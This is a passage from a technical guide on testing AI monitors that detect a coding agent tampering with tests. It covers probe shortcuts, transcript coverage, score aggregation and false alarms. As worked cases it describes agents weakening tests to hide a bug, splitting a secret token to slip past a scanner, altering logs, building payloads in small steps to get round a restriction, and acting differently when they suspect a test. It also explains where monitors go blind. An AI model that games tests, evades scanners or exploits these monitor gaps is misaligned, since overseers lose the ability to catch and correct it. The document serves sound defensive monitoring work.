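Which held-out tests the company needs depends on where the agent will work. If it will only work in the company's current repositories, the engineers don't need to test the monitor on new ones. They almost certainly still need to test it on new kinds of misconduct, because the agent could cheat in ways that nobody labelled.

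Text monitors can fail badly when tested on a kind of misbehaviour they were not trained on. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise safety and permission violations in coding tasks. Its miss rate on that category fell from 59% to 0%, with false alarms on 3% of good cases. The category that matters most to the company is specification gaming in code, which includes reward hacking such as test tampering. There, the miss rate rose from 49% before fine-tuning to 86%, and training on the full range of their data still left it at 70%. The experiment did not test activation probes, which might transfer better or worse.

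### A probe that recognises the repository

Suppose half of the engineers' 200 runs are tampering and half are honest. The engineers looked for tampering in the billing repository, where colleagues had complained about it, and took most of the honest runs from the website repository. Of the 100 tampering runs, 95 come from billing, and of the 100 honest runs, 95 come from the website. A random split into training and test runs leaves these proportions about the same in both sets.

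Now imagine a probe that detects nothing except the repository. It gives every billing run a high score and every website run a low one. For a probe with only two possible scores, the AUROC is the average of two shares:

AUROC = (share of tampering runs scored high + share of honest runs scored low) / 2 = (0.95 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.95

This matches the company's figure. But the probe gives every run in the billing repository the same score, so its AUROC there is 0.5. If the agent makes 1,000 billing runs in a week and tampers in 20 of them, the monitor flags all 1,000.

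A real probe would probably learn to recognize both the repository and the tampering, and the AUROC from a random split can't show how much it relies on each. The repository is easy to recognize because its programming language, libraries and file names affect the activations throughout a run. If the agent does tamper more in the billing repository, then the repository is legitimate evidence, but the company can use that evidence without a probe by reviewing more billing runs.

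The engineers can fix this by holding out whole repositories, which requires several repositories that each contain both tampering and honest runs. With eight, they could train on seven, test on the eighth, and repeat until each had served as the test. They should compute the AUROC within each repository. A pooled AUROC would also compare tampering runs in one repository with honest runs in another, so the monitor could again score well by recognizing the repository.

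Published splits can leak in similar ways. Gao checked a public dataset for predicting whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, and found that 207 of the 969 distinct requests in the test set (21%) were also in the training set. Of these, 52 were among the cases he had set aside for choosing thresholds. He had to repeat the analysis on the 762 requests that appeared only in the test set to learn whether the leak mattered. It had done little harm. Without the shared requests, the activation monitor's AUROC rose from 0.934 to 0.942, and its detection rate at the stricter threshold fell from 71.9% to 70.7%.

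Text that identifies a case can also cause leakage. In an early version of Gao's test with tool-using agents, the prompt contained a marker that identified the case. He replaced it with the same marker in every case before recording any data for the monitors. The company's transcripts might contain ticket numbers, branch names or dates that also identify cases.

### How the Gemini study divided its data

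Kramár and colleagues designed their test around the ways real use differs from training. No prompt appeared in more than one of the three sets, and nine types of prompt appeared only in the test. Two of the nine consisted of very long prompts, one type harmless and the other containing attacks. The table lists the other seven, with test errors for a simple linear probe, the more elaborate probe chosen for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash given the prompt as text. The chosen probe learns which tokens to weight most, averages over windows of ten tokens, and takes the highest average.

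| Type of prompt in the test | In training? | In validation? | Error | Linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | False alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security questions | Yes | No | False alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations about security | Yes | No | False alarms | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
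| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Misses | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that build up over a conversation | Yes | No | Misses | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks added | No | No | Misses | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that a model rewrote as stories | No | No | Misses | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The researchers set the thresholds on data that differed from the test data, to avoid tuning them to the test. The ordinary prompts for training came from one Google product, and those for validation and testing came from another. None of the ordinary validation prompts involved coding, but all of the ordinary test prompts did. The 0.7% false alarm rate therefore comes from a threshold set without any harmless coding prompts from the second product. A deployed threshold is always in a similar position, because developers set it on past traffic and users then send different prompts.

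Whether the training data included a type of prompt does not reliably predict how well a probe will handle it. Training included attacks that build up over a conversation, yet the chosen probe missed three times as many of these as of short attacks. Training did not include the jailbreaks, yet the probe missed fewer attacks with them than without, perhaps because the added jailbreak text itself looks suspicious. The linear probe, trained on the same data, did worse with jailbreaks and missed most of those attacks. Developers therefore have to measure how each change in the type of prompt affects the probe they intend to use.

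Some of the differences between probes could be due to chance. The published false-alarm rates are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test had only 61 harmless conversations. If so, the chosen probe's rate of 11.5% represents seven false alarms, and the linear probe's 8.2% represents five.

The company could copy the Gemini study's design by training the monitor on some repositories, setting its threshold on others, and testing it on the rest with kinds of tampering absent from the first two sets. It would also have to test the monitor under a different harness, which wasn't relevant to the Gemini study because its probes were applied to prompts rather than to agents' work.

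### Shortcuts and how to find them

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the developers' data but is not what the label means, such as the repository in the example above. Holding out repositories removes that shortcut, but others can be present in every repository. For example, tampering runs may be longer because the agent first tries and fails to repair the code.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of seven open models to separate malicious requests from harmless ones. The malicious requests came from one public dataset and the harmless requests from another. The probes were over 98% accurate on new requests from the same two datasets, but they recognised only 0–43% of malicious requests from two other datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench. They correctly classified 79–95% of the requests in a new harmless dataset,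 but a probe that labels nearly everything harmless would also score well on that test.

The researchers then examined what the probes had learned. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84–100% accuracy when trained and tested on the original datasets, so a probe could score well on them without recognizing harm. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious requests but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests. After GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of a separate set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

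The collapse in accuracy on new datasets may be partly due to the threshold. If the probe gave all the new requests lower scores but still ranked the malicious ones above the harmless ones, a new threshold would restore much of the accuracy. But no threshold can fix the false alarms on requests about bread if the probe scores them as high as requests about bombs. The results also don't show that the activations lack information about harm, since a probe trained on two datasets with different styles can tell them apart by style without using that information.

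Benign cases that look like the bad ones are the most useful addition to a test. Li, Fan and Zhuang used such cases in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) to test a linear probe on a model that operates websites from screenshots. In the attack cases, a banner with a malicious instruction covered part of the page, and the probe separated these from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then added a gibberish banner with the same position, font and colour to the same screenshots. The probe could not reliably tell the malicious banners from the gibberish. The comparison used only 20 pairs and could have missed a moderate difference, so Li and colleagues conclude only that the 0.998 is no evidence that the probe detects malicious instructions, not that the probe ignored content.

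Another test used attacks hidden in a page's underlying text or in a tool's output. A classifier that used four numbers, including the step number and the prompt's length, had a perfect AUROC of 1.000, while the probes had 0.705 and 0.771. One of the four numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean case and positive for every attack. A deployed monitor has no clean version to compare with, but the result shows that a classifier can separate attacks from clean cases in this dataset without using the text of any instruction.

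Shuffling the labels tests for a different fault. The engineers assign the labels at random, retrain the probe, and expect a test AUROC of about 0.5, as Silva and colleagues found with their coding agents. A higher figure means that something has leaked. For example, steps from one run may be on both sides of the split, and the probe has memorised the run. But shuffling also breaks the link between the label and any shortcut, so the probe that only recognises the billing repository would pass. To expose that shortcut, the engineers can give each repository, instead of each run, a random label. If a probe trained on these labels predicts them on a random split of runs, it can recognise repositories, and the split lets it score well by doing so.

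Matched cases go further because they make the shortcut useless. For the company, the obvious shortcut is that the agent edited a test. The engineers can build cases for all four combinations, here with the earlier example of a discount that should reduce an order of 50 euros to 45:

| | The agent edits the test | The agent leaves the test alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Changes 45 to 44.99 to hide a rounding error | Writes code that returns 45 for this one order |
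| Honest | Changes 45 to 40 because the user asked for a 20% discount | Repairs the rounding |

With equal numbers of each, a probe that detects only test edits has an AUROC of 0.5. The engineers would have to extend their labelling rule to cover the hard-coded answer, which doesn't involve editing a test.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) applies this design to probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. The study varies format and purpose separately by including tests written as conversations and real requests laid out like exam questions. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the usual probes mainly tracked format, but training on suitably paired examples recovered a genuine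 signal about context.

A monitor can learn to rely on the wording of its training pairs instead of the behavior it is meant to detect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length, and tested on four separate datasets, but 16 pairs can represent only a few ways of announcing a test. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that probes built from different phrasings of the same concept point in much less similar directions than probes built from one phrasing and different examples. If the company uses a written instruction to make the agent tamper, it should therefore vary the instruction's wording and reserve some versions for the test.

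### When the agent suspects a test

If the company's engineers collect examples of tampering in staged environments and examples of honest runs from ordinary work, a probe can separate the two by detecting evaluation awareness, the agent's suspicion that it is being tested. In real use the agent would mostly lack that suspicion, so the probe would rarely raise an alarm even when the agent tampered.

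The agent's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it suspects a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) looked for signs of suspicion in the activations of Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The researchers used the autoencoder to describe the activations at 50 random tokens of each transcript, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test.

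They applied this to 16 safety or capability evaluations. In ten of them, more than 5% of the transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26% for problems in SWE-bench Verified and 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding, compared with less than 1% for ordinary use of the claude.ai chat service. Among 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding agent, two counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

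These figures give a rough estimate of how much the shortcut could help a probe. If all tampering runs came from SWE-bench Verified and all honest runs from that internal use, a probe that responded only to measured awareness would have an AUROC of (0.26 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.61. That is far below 0.95, but the measure probably misses much of the model's awareness. In one evaluation, the model stated its suspicion more often than the method detected it, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell near the relevant words.

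Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved as it should. It rose when they pushed the activations towards awareness of being tested and fell when they pushed the other way. More realistic wording lowered it or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they rewrote, though several of the differences were within the noise. They regard the measure as a way to compare conditions, not as the probability that the model suspects a test. The descriptions can also contain made-up claims about the text.

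Collecting honest and tampering runs in the same staged environment removes the simplest form of the problem, but the agent's suspicion of a test can still mislead the probe. An agent may behave better when it suspects a test. The honest runs would then contain more suspicion than the tampering runs, and the probe could learn to treat the absence of suspicion as a sign of misconduct. Such a probe would raise false alarms throughout ordinary work, where suspicion is rare. To check for this before training, the engineers could compare measured awareness in the two groups. Anthropic says the method takes too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript, but a sample would be enough.

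### Public benchmarks and access to activations

Public benchmarks can supply kinds of misconduct that the company has not seen. A benchmark made up of finished transcripts provides only text, so any activations recorded from it are off-policy. A benchmark that has an agent act in an environment can provide activations from the agent itself, as long as the researcher can run the model and record them.

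| Benchmark | Cases | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMonitor-Bench, by Yang and colleagues | 1,505 pairs of bad and good responses in question answering, coding and reasoning | Text only, unless a model rereads the responses |
| Hack-Verifiable TextArena, by Roth and colleagues | Text games with planted ways to cheat | Obtainable by running an open model in the games |
| AgentDojo, as used by Gao | Tasks in which a tool's output contains an attacker's instructions | Obtainable; Gao recorded them from Qwen2.5-7B |

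AutoMonitor-Bench contains 876 cases of specification gaming, and two experts had to agree on each bad response. The benchmark is valuable because it pairs each bad response with a good response to the same request. However, some of the coding pairs are secure and insecure versions of a program, which are very different from an agent's file edits over many steps.

The games provide real behaviour and labels that software can check, but the kinds of misconduct that occur depend on the agent. In the tests by Roth and colleagues, the open model Gemma 4 31B exploited planted bugs in 36% of its runs but never read a hidden solution or an opponent's instructions. An engineer could train a probe on Gemma's use of bugs, but would have no examples from that model to test it on the other two kinds of misconduct. GPT-OSS 120B did both single-player hacks, exploiting bugs in 44% of runs and reading hidden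 solutions in 11%, so a probe trained on one could at least be tested on the other.

Neither the games nor AgentDojo closely resembles test tampering. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems with tests altered so that no correct solution can pass, comes closer. Because it contains problems rather than finished transcripts, the company could in principle run its own agent on the problems and record the activations.

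### What a pass allows the company to claim

Li and colleagues propose that a good score should support claims only about the cases and data split used in the test. Suppose the company's probe does well on four held-out repositories, on matched cases in which both honest and tampering runs edit tests. The engineers may then say that, with this model and harness, the probe ranks runs that tamper by editing tests above runs that edit tests legitimately, in repositories not used to train it. They may not call it a cheating detector, because they tested it on only one kind of cheating, or a deception detector, because their labels do not record deception.

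Four repositories are also few, however many runs each contains. If the engineers picked them at random from all those in which the agent will work, and the probe succeeded in n out of n, the 95% upper limit on the share of repositories where it fails is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 53% for n = 4 and 26% for n = 10. Adding another thousand runs from the same four repositories does not change it.

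The test is also weak evidence of how often the monitor will be wrong in daily use. Half of its cases are tampering, and the engineers selected the honest ones for their difficulty. In ordinary work, perhaps one run in a hundred is tampering, and most honest runs never touch the code's tests. The false alarm rate could be much lower than in the test, or it could be higher if ordinary work contains something the engineers didn't think to include.

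The company doesn't need a perfect benchmark before it starts running the probe. It could run the probe in shadow mode and have people review the flagged runs along with a random sample of runs from every repository. This review would turn up spontaneous tampering of kinds nobody had staged. The engineers would have to decide in advance which of those cases to use for improving the probe and which to hold out for the next test.

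## Whether the monitor sees the whole run

Shadow running tests the monitor only on the data it receives. If the software around the agent records only half of a run, the monitor scores that half, and a reviewer who opens the record reads the same half. The engineers therefore need to know what a complete run contains and how much of it reaches the monitor.

### What a full transcript contains

Silva and colleagues write a coding run as an alternation of responses and tool outputs,

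A₁, O₁, A₂, O₂, …, A_S, O_S

where A_s is everything the model writes at step s and O_s is what the tool returns. This fits the simple harness they used. Other harnesses also start further agents, retry failed calls and shorten the history when it grows too long, so the record branches and parts of it can disappear.

| Part of the run | Example | How a monitor can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The operator's standing rules, the user's request | The recorder starts at the user's message |
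| Reasoning | The agent weighs two repairs | The harness deletes old reasoning before the next step |
| Tool calls | A command that runs the tests | The log keeps the command but not the script it started |
| Tool results | The test output | The log keeps only the first lines of a long output |
| File changes | A new value in a configuration file | A script makes the change, so no edit command appears |
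| Sub-agents | A second agent searches the code for the first | The harness files its work as a separate run |
| Retries | A failed call and its replacement | The replacement overwrites the failure |
| Dropped context | The first 40 steps | The harness replaces them with a summary |

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so when a long run nears that limit, the harness may have the agent summarise the earlier steps and continue from the summary. If the summary leaves out an edit that a reviewer would want to know about, a monitor that scores only the text present at the end of the run will miss that edit. The monitor also needs the user's original instructions, because the agent may lose track of them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs.

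### A run in which every step looks ordinary

In the earlier discount example, a user reports that an order totals 44.99 euros, but a test expects 45. Suppose the agent works on the bug for 60 steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Why a programmer might do the same |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Runs the tests and gets 44.99 | To reproduce the fault |
| 14–26 | Tries three repairs and undoes each one | Each repair broke something else |
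| 31 | Moves the comparison that the billing tests share into one function | To remove duplicated code |
| 38 | Gives that function a tolerance, set to zero | Programs often compare decimals with a tolerance |
| 47 | Sets the tolerance for billing tests to one cent | To avoid failures from harmless rounding |
| 52 | Runs the tests, which all pass | To check the work |
| 60 | Reports that the rounding error is fixed | To close the task |

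The code still returns 44.99, and the test now accepts it. Under the company's rule this is tampering, because the agent made a correct test pass by weakening it without the user's approval. The agent never changed the line containing the 45. Step 38 changes no result, and a one-cent tolerance looks unremarkable to a reviewer who doesn't know about step 9. Only the steps together show that the agent hid the fault it was asked to repair.

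OpenAI encountered a real case like this in its internal use of a long-running model. A scanner blocked the agent after detecting an authentication token, a string that grants access to a system. The agent then split the token into two fragments and had its program join them at run time, so the scanner never found the whole string. OpenAI concluded that approving actions one at a time was no longer enough, and built a monitor that reads the run as it develops and can pause the session. In replays of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the misses to be low in severity. It gave no rates, and the replays did not always reproduce the original misconduct. The agent with the token had also stated its purpose in its reasoning and in comments to the user, which makes detection much easier than in the discount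 example.

A monitor that reads only prompts would give the discount run the same score as a run in which the agent repairs the rounding, because the user's request is the same in both.

Reading the final answer is not much better for a text monitor, since an honest agent would also report that it had fixed the error. An activation monitor has an advantage because the vectors at the final answer draw on everything still in the context, possibly including steps 9 and 47. But if the harness had already summarised the first 50 steps, the vectors would draw on the summary instead. The alarm would also come after the agent had finished.

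If a monitor reads only the last token, one vector has to represent all 60 steps. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of forecasting rather than coding, explains that a single activation holds earlier context in compressed and filtered form, and that combining many positions recovers information that no single one retains. A monitor can instead read the last token before every step. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a probe of this kind in *vLLM Hook v1*. It estimates whether an agent's next action will follow an instruction that an attacker planted in a tool result. In the discount run, it would produce 60 scores, each for a next action that looks acceptable by itself.

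To catch the discount run, a probe has to rely on the model's own links between steps. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) found such links by training a small probe on Qwen3-32B to recover which earlier tool outputs had supplied arguments to which later calls. The probe did much better than a control with random labels and a baseline that used only the positions of the calls. Its advantage shrank as the order of the calls became enough to predict the links, and vanished when the model planned all its calls at once. Altering activations at one point in the model changed the probe's reading at a later point but did not change the tool call. These results suggest that the residual stream carries some record of which outputs led to which calls. The experiment did not address the much harder question of whether the residual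 stream also represents that a tolerance set at step 47 conceals a failure from step 9.

### What the monitoring harness has to do

The monitoring harness is the software that records a run and passes text and activations to the monitor. At a minimum, it must capture the whole run, which means recording activations as the model computes them. Servers usually save intermediate results for text they have already processed and reuse them at the next step, so a recorder that starts at step 30 may get no activations for the first 29 steps. If the server doesn't save these results, the model rereads the whole history at every step. In a 60-step run, a recorder that doesn't remove the repeats would store the user's request 60 times, and an average over all stored tokens would count it 60 times instead of once.

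The harness must also match each activation to its token and step. Silva and colleagues define a function σ(t) that gives the step in which the model wrote token t. The company would need to store the run, sub-agent, layer and model version as well. An error of one step can spoil a test. If the engineers want to predict the edit at step 47 but include activations from step 48, the model's input already contains the report that the edit succeeded. The probe would then appear to predict the edit when it had only detected that report.

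A coding agent can run commands and delete files, so the record must be stored where the agent cannot alter it. In its technical report on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to alter their message logs, though no attempt it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. The company with the discount fault could send the record of each step to a separate machine before the agent harness executes the next command. This would also protect the record if the agent emptied a directory by accident.

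Finally, the harness has to count what it lost:

coverage = tokens the monitor scored / tokens it should have scored

The engineers should compute the same share for runs, because one missing sub-agent can matter more than thousands of missing lines of test output. They should also find out which runs are missing. Suppose the agent tampers in 100 of 10,000 runs, and the recorder fails on the longest 200. The monitor still receives 98% of runs, but if the agent tends to get stuck and cheat in long runs, the missing 200 might include 30 of the tampering cases. A monitor that catches 80% of the remaining 70 would catch 56 of the original 100. If the harness also stores a missing score as zero, the lost runs may be counted as clean.

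### How much OpenAI's internal monitor covers

OpenAI has given the fullest public account of transcript coverage for coding agents. In March, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a monitor that had been operating for five months on tens of millions of internal coding runs. It is a text monitor, but a probe depends on much of the same recording.

OpenAI's monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking and receives the whole conversation, including user, developer and assistant messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. It assigns a category and a severity within 30 minutes of the end of a session, and passes suspicious cases to people. This is soon enough to investigate an action but too late to prevent it. OpenAI hopes eventually to check actions before the agent takes them.

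Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in custom or local setups. Out of ten million runs, as many as 10,000 could still go unmonitored, and they are not a random sample.

No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff had deliberately provoked misconduct to test the system. In one case, an agent that had been denied access tried several ways round the restriction and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked obviously wrong. It eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour and rewrote them, which made similar incidents rarer but didn't end them.

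These alert counts don't show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI's main evidence is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, plus others they hadn't. But employees mostly report what they notice, and conspicuous misconduct is probably easier for a monitor to find too. Suppose 100 runs contain misconduct, 20 of it blatant and 80 subtle. If the monitor catches all 20 blatant cases and 10 subtle ones, and employees report eight of the blatant cases, the monitor has flagged 100% of the employee reports but 30% of the misconduct. Tarre doesn't give the number of reports, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic. The monitor performed perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

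The coverage figure also depends on what counts as traffic. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) describes monitoring of "a significant majority" of internal coding use, a looser claim than 99.9%. The monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A monitor can thus cover nearly all ordinary coding and still not run where serious misconduct happens. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning during all evaluations and all tool-using reinforcement learning.

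OpenAI also claims, based on its own retrospective tests, that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But during the investigation the company had used hindsight to improve its monitor's recall on this kind of behaviour, so a new kind of incident would be a harder test.

### Who can read the agent's activations

The residual stream exists only in the memory of the machines that run the model, so whoever operates those machines controls access to it. OpenAI can therefore use activation probes in its internal monitoring.

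A company that serves an open model on its own machines can do the same with extra software. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, does not normally give access to their internal states. Ko and colleagues provide a plug-in that records these states at chosen layers and token positions. It slows the model slightly but doesn't change what it writes. The company with the tampering agent must serve its model this way, since its engineers could not otherwise have trained a probe on a middle layer.

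A customer who uses a closed model over the internet gets text back and cannot compute the model's activations without its weights. The provider could run a probe for the customer, but someone would have to supply labels that fit the customer's definition of tampering.

Such a customer might instead give the transcript to an open model and train a probe on that model's activations. This can produce a useful monitor, but this reviewer model computes its activations from the text with its own weights. If the agent's activations reflect that the tolerance will hide the failure, but the agent writes nothing about it, the reviewer's activations can contain that information only if the reviewer works it out from the transcript. A probe on a reviewer is therefore a text monitor, and its results are not evidence that the agent's activations reveal anything.

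If the agent is an open model that somebody else serves, the customer can run the saved transcript through a copy of the same model and recover nearly the same activations. This requires the exact tokens that the model processed at each step, including its reasoning and any context that the harness later dropped. The customer also has to pay for a second pass through the model, and the scores can be used to block an action only if that pass is run before the action is taken.

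A single run can mix these cases. If the company's agent delegates a search to a sub-agent on a closed model, the probe can score what the sub-agent reports back but not the activations that produced it. The harness should record this as a gap in activation coverage even if it has the sub-agent's full text.

### Combining thousands of token scores

Even with complete capture, the monitor has to turn thousands of token scores into one. Let s_t be the probe's score at token t of a run with n tokens. The mean is

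S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n

An exponential moving average keeps a running score in which older tokens count for less and less:

e₀ = 0, e_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·e_{t−1}, S = the largest e_t

Kramár and colleagues use α = 0.5, so each new token supplies half of the running score.

An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It first passes each activation through a small neural network to get a vector y_t, then uses one learned vector, q, to set the weights and another, v, to set the scores:

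S = Σ exp(q·y_t)·(v·y_t) / Σ exp(q·y_t)

Both sums run over all tokens. A probe usually has several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and adds up their results. MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, drops the weights and takes the highest-scoring token for each head h:

S = Σ_h max_t (v_h·y_t)

Suppose a run has 10,000 tokens, of which 20 score 5 and the rest score −1. The mean is (20 × 5 − 9,980) / 10,000 = −0.988, barely above the −1 it would be if every token scored −1. The maximum is 5. The table also covers the other rules and an honest run in which a single token happens to score 5. It assumes attention has one head and gives each high-scoring token e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of an ordinary one.

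| Rule | All tokens at −1 | One stray token at 5 | 20 tokens at 5, far apart | 20 tokens at 5, in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1 | −0.999 | −0.988 | −0.988 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Highest average of ten tokens in a row | −1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 5 |
| Attention | −1 | −0.91 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Maximum (MultiMax with one head) | −1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The moving average starts at −0.5 on the clean run because e₀ is zero. The maximum detects the 20 suspicious tokens whether they are together or scattered, but it gives the same score to the honest run with one stray token, and longer runs are more likely to contain one. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens removes most of a stray token's effect, but it works only if the suspicious tokens are close together.

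A threshold of −0.99 would separate the two means if every honest run scored exactly −1. But honest runs differ in language, task and length, and if their means vary by even 0.05, a gap of 0.012 is too small to be useful.

Attention delays the dilution but doesn't stop it. With the same weights, 20 high-scoring tokens give a score of 4.66 in a run of 200 tokens, 0.38 in a run of 10,000, and −0.83 in a run of 100,000. Each ordinary token has little weight, but as the run grows, the ordinary tokens together eventually outweigh the 20 high-scoring ones.

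Developers can effectively shorten the run by scoring only some of its tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a mask to select which tokens a probe scores, and Silva and colleagues read only tokens that the agent wrote. If the agent wrote 1,000 of the 10,000 tokens, including all 20 suspicious ones, excluding the tool outputs raises the mean from −0.988 to −0.88, which is still close to −1. Excluding them also stops the probe from directly scoring a malicious instruction in a tool result, although the agent's later activations may reflect it.

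### What happened on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on prompts far longer than any in their training data. They padded harmless coding requests with related public code until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks similarly, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last block of code.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
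|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Chosen probe, attention within windows of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe with a mean failed almost completely on long contexts, as the arithmetic predicts. It had missed only 13.7% of short attacks, so an engineer who tested it only on short prompts would not have seen the problem. In Kramár and colleagues' figures, attention raised no false alarms on long contexts but missed 88% of attacks, which fits dilution. These figures contradict their statement that attention produces too many alarms on long contexts.

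The chosen probe uses windows adapted from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which takes a plain average within each window instead of using attention weights. The published rates are consistent with a test of 231 long attacks and 812 long harmless prompts. If those counts are right, the chosen probe missed seven attacks and raised ten false alarms, so its lead over similar designs could easily be chance, but its lead over the mean is unlikely to be.

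Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, but it made training 22 times as expensive, because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the accelerators' memory. A probe with a better combining rule got similar results from training on short prompts.

Changing the combining rule after training can also cause errors. When Kramár and colleagues trained probes with attention and then scored them with MultiMax, the selected probe missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language* (2026) reports that a direction fitted at the last token ranked cases worse in all six comparisons when the researchers scored every token and took the maximum, with a loss of up to 0.10 in AUROC. The researchers conclude only that such a direction does not transfer to scoring every token,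 and they do not reject scoring every token in general. The engineers should therefore repeat their tests and reset the threshold whenever they change the combining rule.

Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can produce a score at every step without a second pass over earlier tokens, because it can keep the two sums in its formula and add each new token's contribution to them. They did not test whether a probe could flag a model's work partway through. The monitoring harness would have to preserve the sums when the agent's context is cut, and checking the score at every step gives an honest run more chances to trigger a false alarm.

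Each long attack contained a harmful request in one place, and the difficulty was finding it among harmless code, whereas the discount run may contain no such passage. All the combining rules work on scores for individual tokens, so none can connect the tolerance at step 47 with the failure at step 9 unless the activations at some token already represent that connection.

The engineers can test this by comparing the run with a matched honest one. They would give the agent the same repository and steps 31 to 47, but have the user ask for a one-cent tolerance because the amounts come from currency conversion. If the probe scores the two runs alike, the activations it reads do not distinguish them, and a longer record or a different rule for combining scores is unlikely to help.

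## How many false alarms a monitor raises in use

Suppose the company's probe passes that test and scores the run with the hidden rounding error higher than the matching honest run. The engineers still have to choose the score at which the monitor raises an alarm and estimate how many honest runs will exceed it in daily use, and they can't determine either from their AUROC of 0.95.

The AUROC averages a monitor's true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. A 1% limit on false positives covers only the first hundredth of that range. This is why, of the two monitors with an AUROC of 0.95 in the earlier example, one caught 95% of the tampering within the limit and the other caught none.

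Improving detection at a low false positive rate can lower the AUROC. In his case study on predicting a model's refusals, Gao retrained the monitor, optimizing only its performance at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate under 10%, it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, and its false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao treats this as exploratory because he had already seen the test results. A version designed for a 5% limit did much worse than the original.

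### One alarm per step, run or task

The alarm unit is the piece of an agent's work that one alarm blocks or sends for review. It could be a step, a run, or a user's task, which may take several runs if the agent retries. If a reviewer opens the whole transcript whenever any step raises an alarm, the unit is the run, and an honest run counts as a false alarm if any of its steps exceeds the threshold.

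Let p be the chance that an honest step raises an alarm, and n the number of steps in the run. If the steps are independent, the chance that none of them raises an alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| False alarms per step | Runs of 10 steps with an alarm | Runs of 50 steps | Runs of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
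| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

In practice the steps of a run are not independent. A run in an unusual programming language, for instance, may get high scores from beginning to end. Without independence, the engineers can say only that

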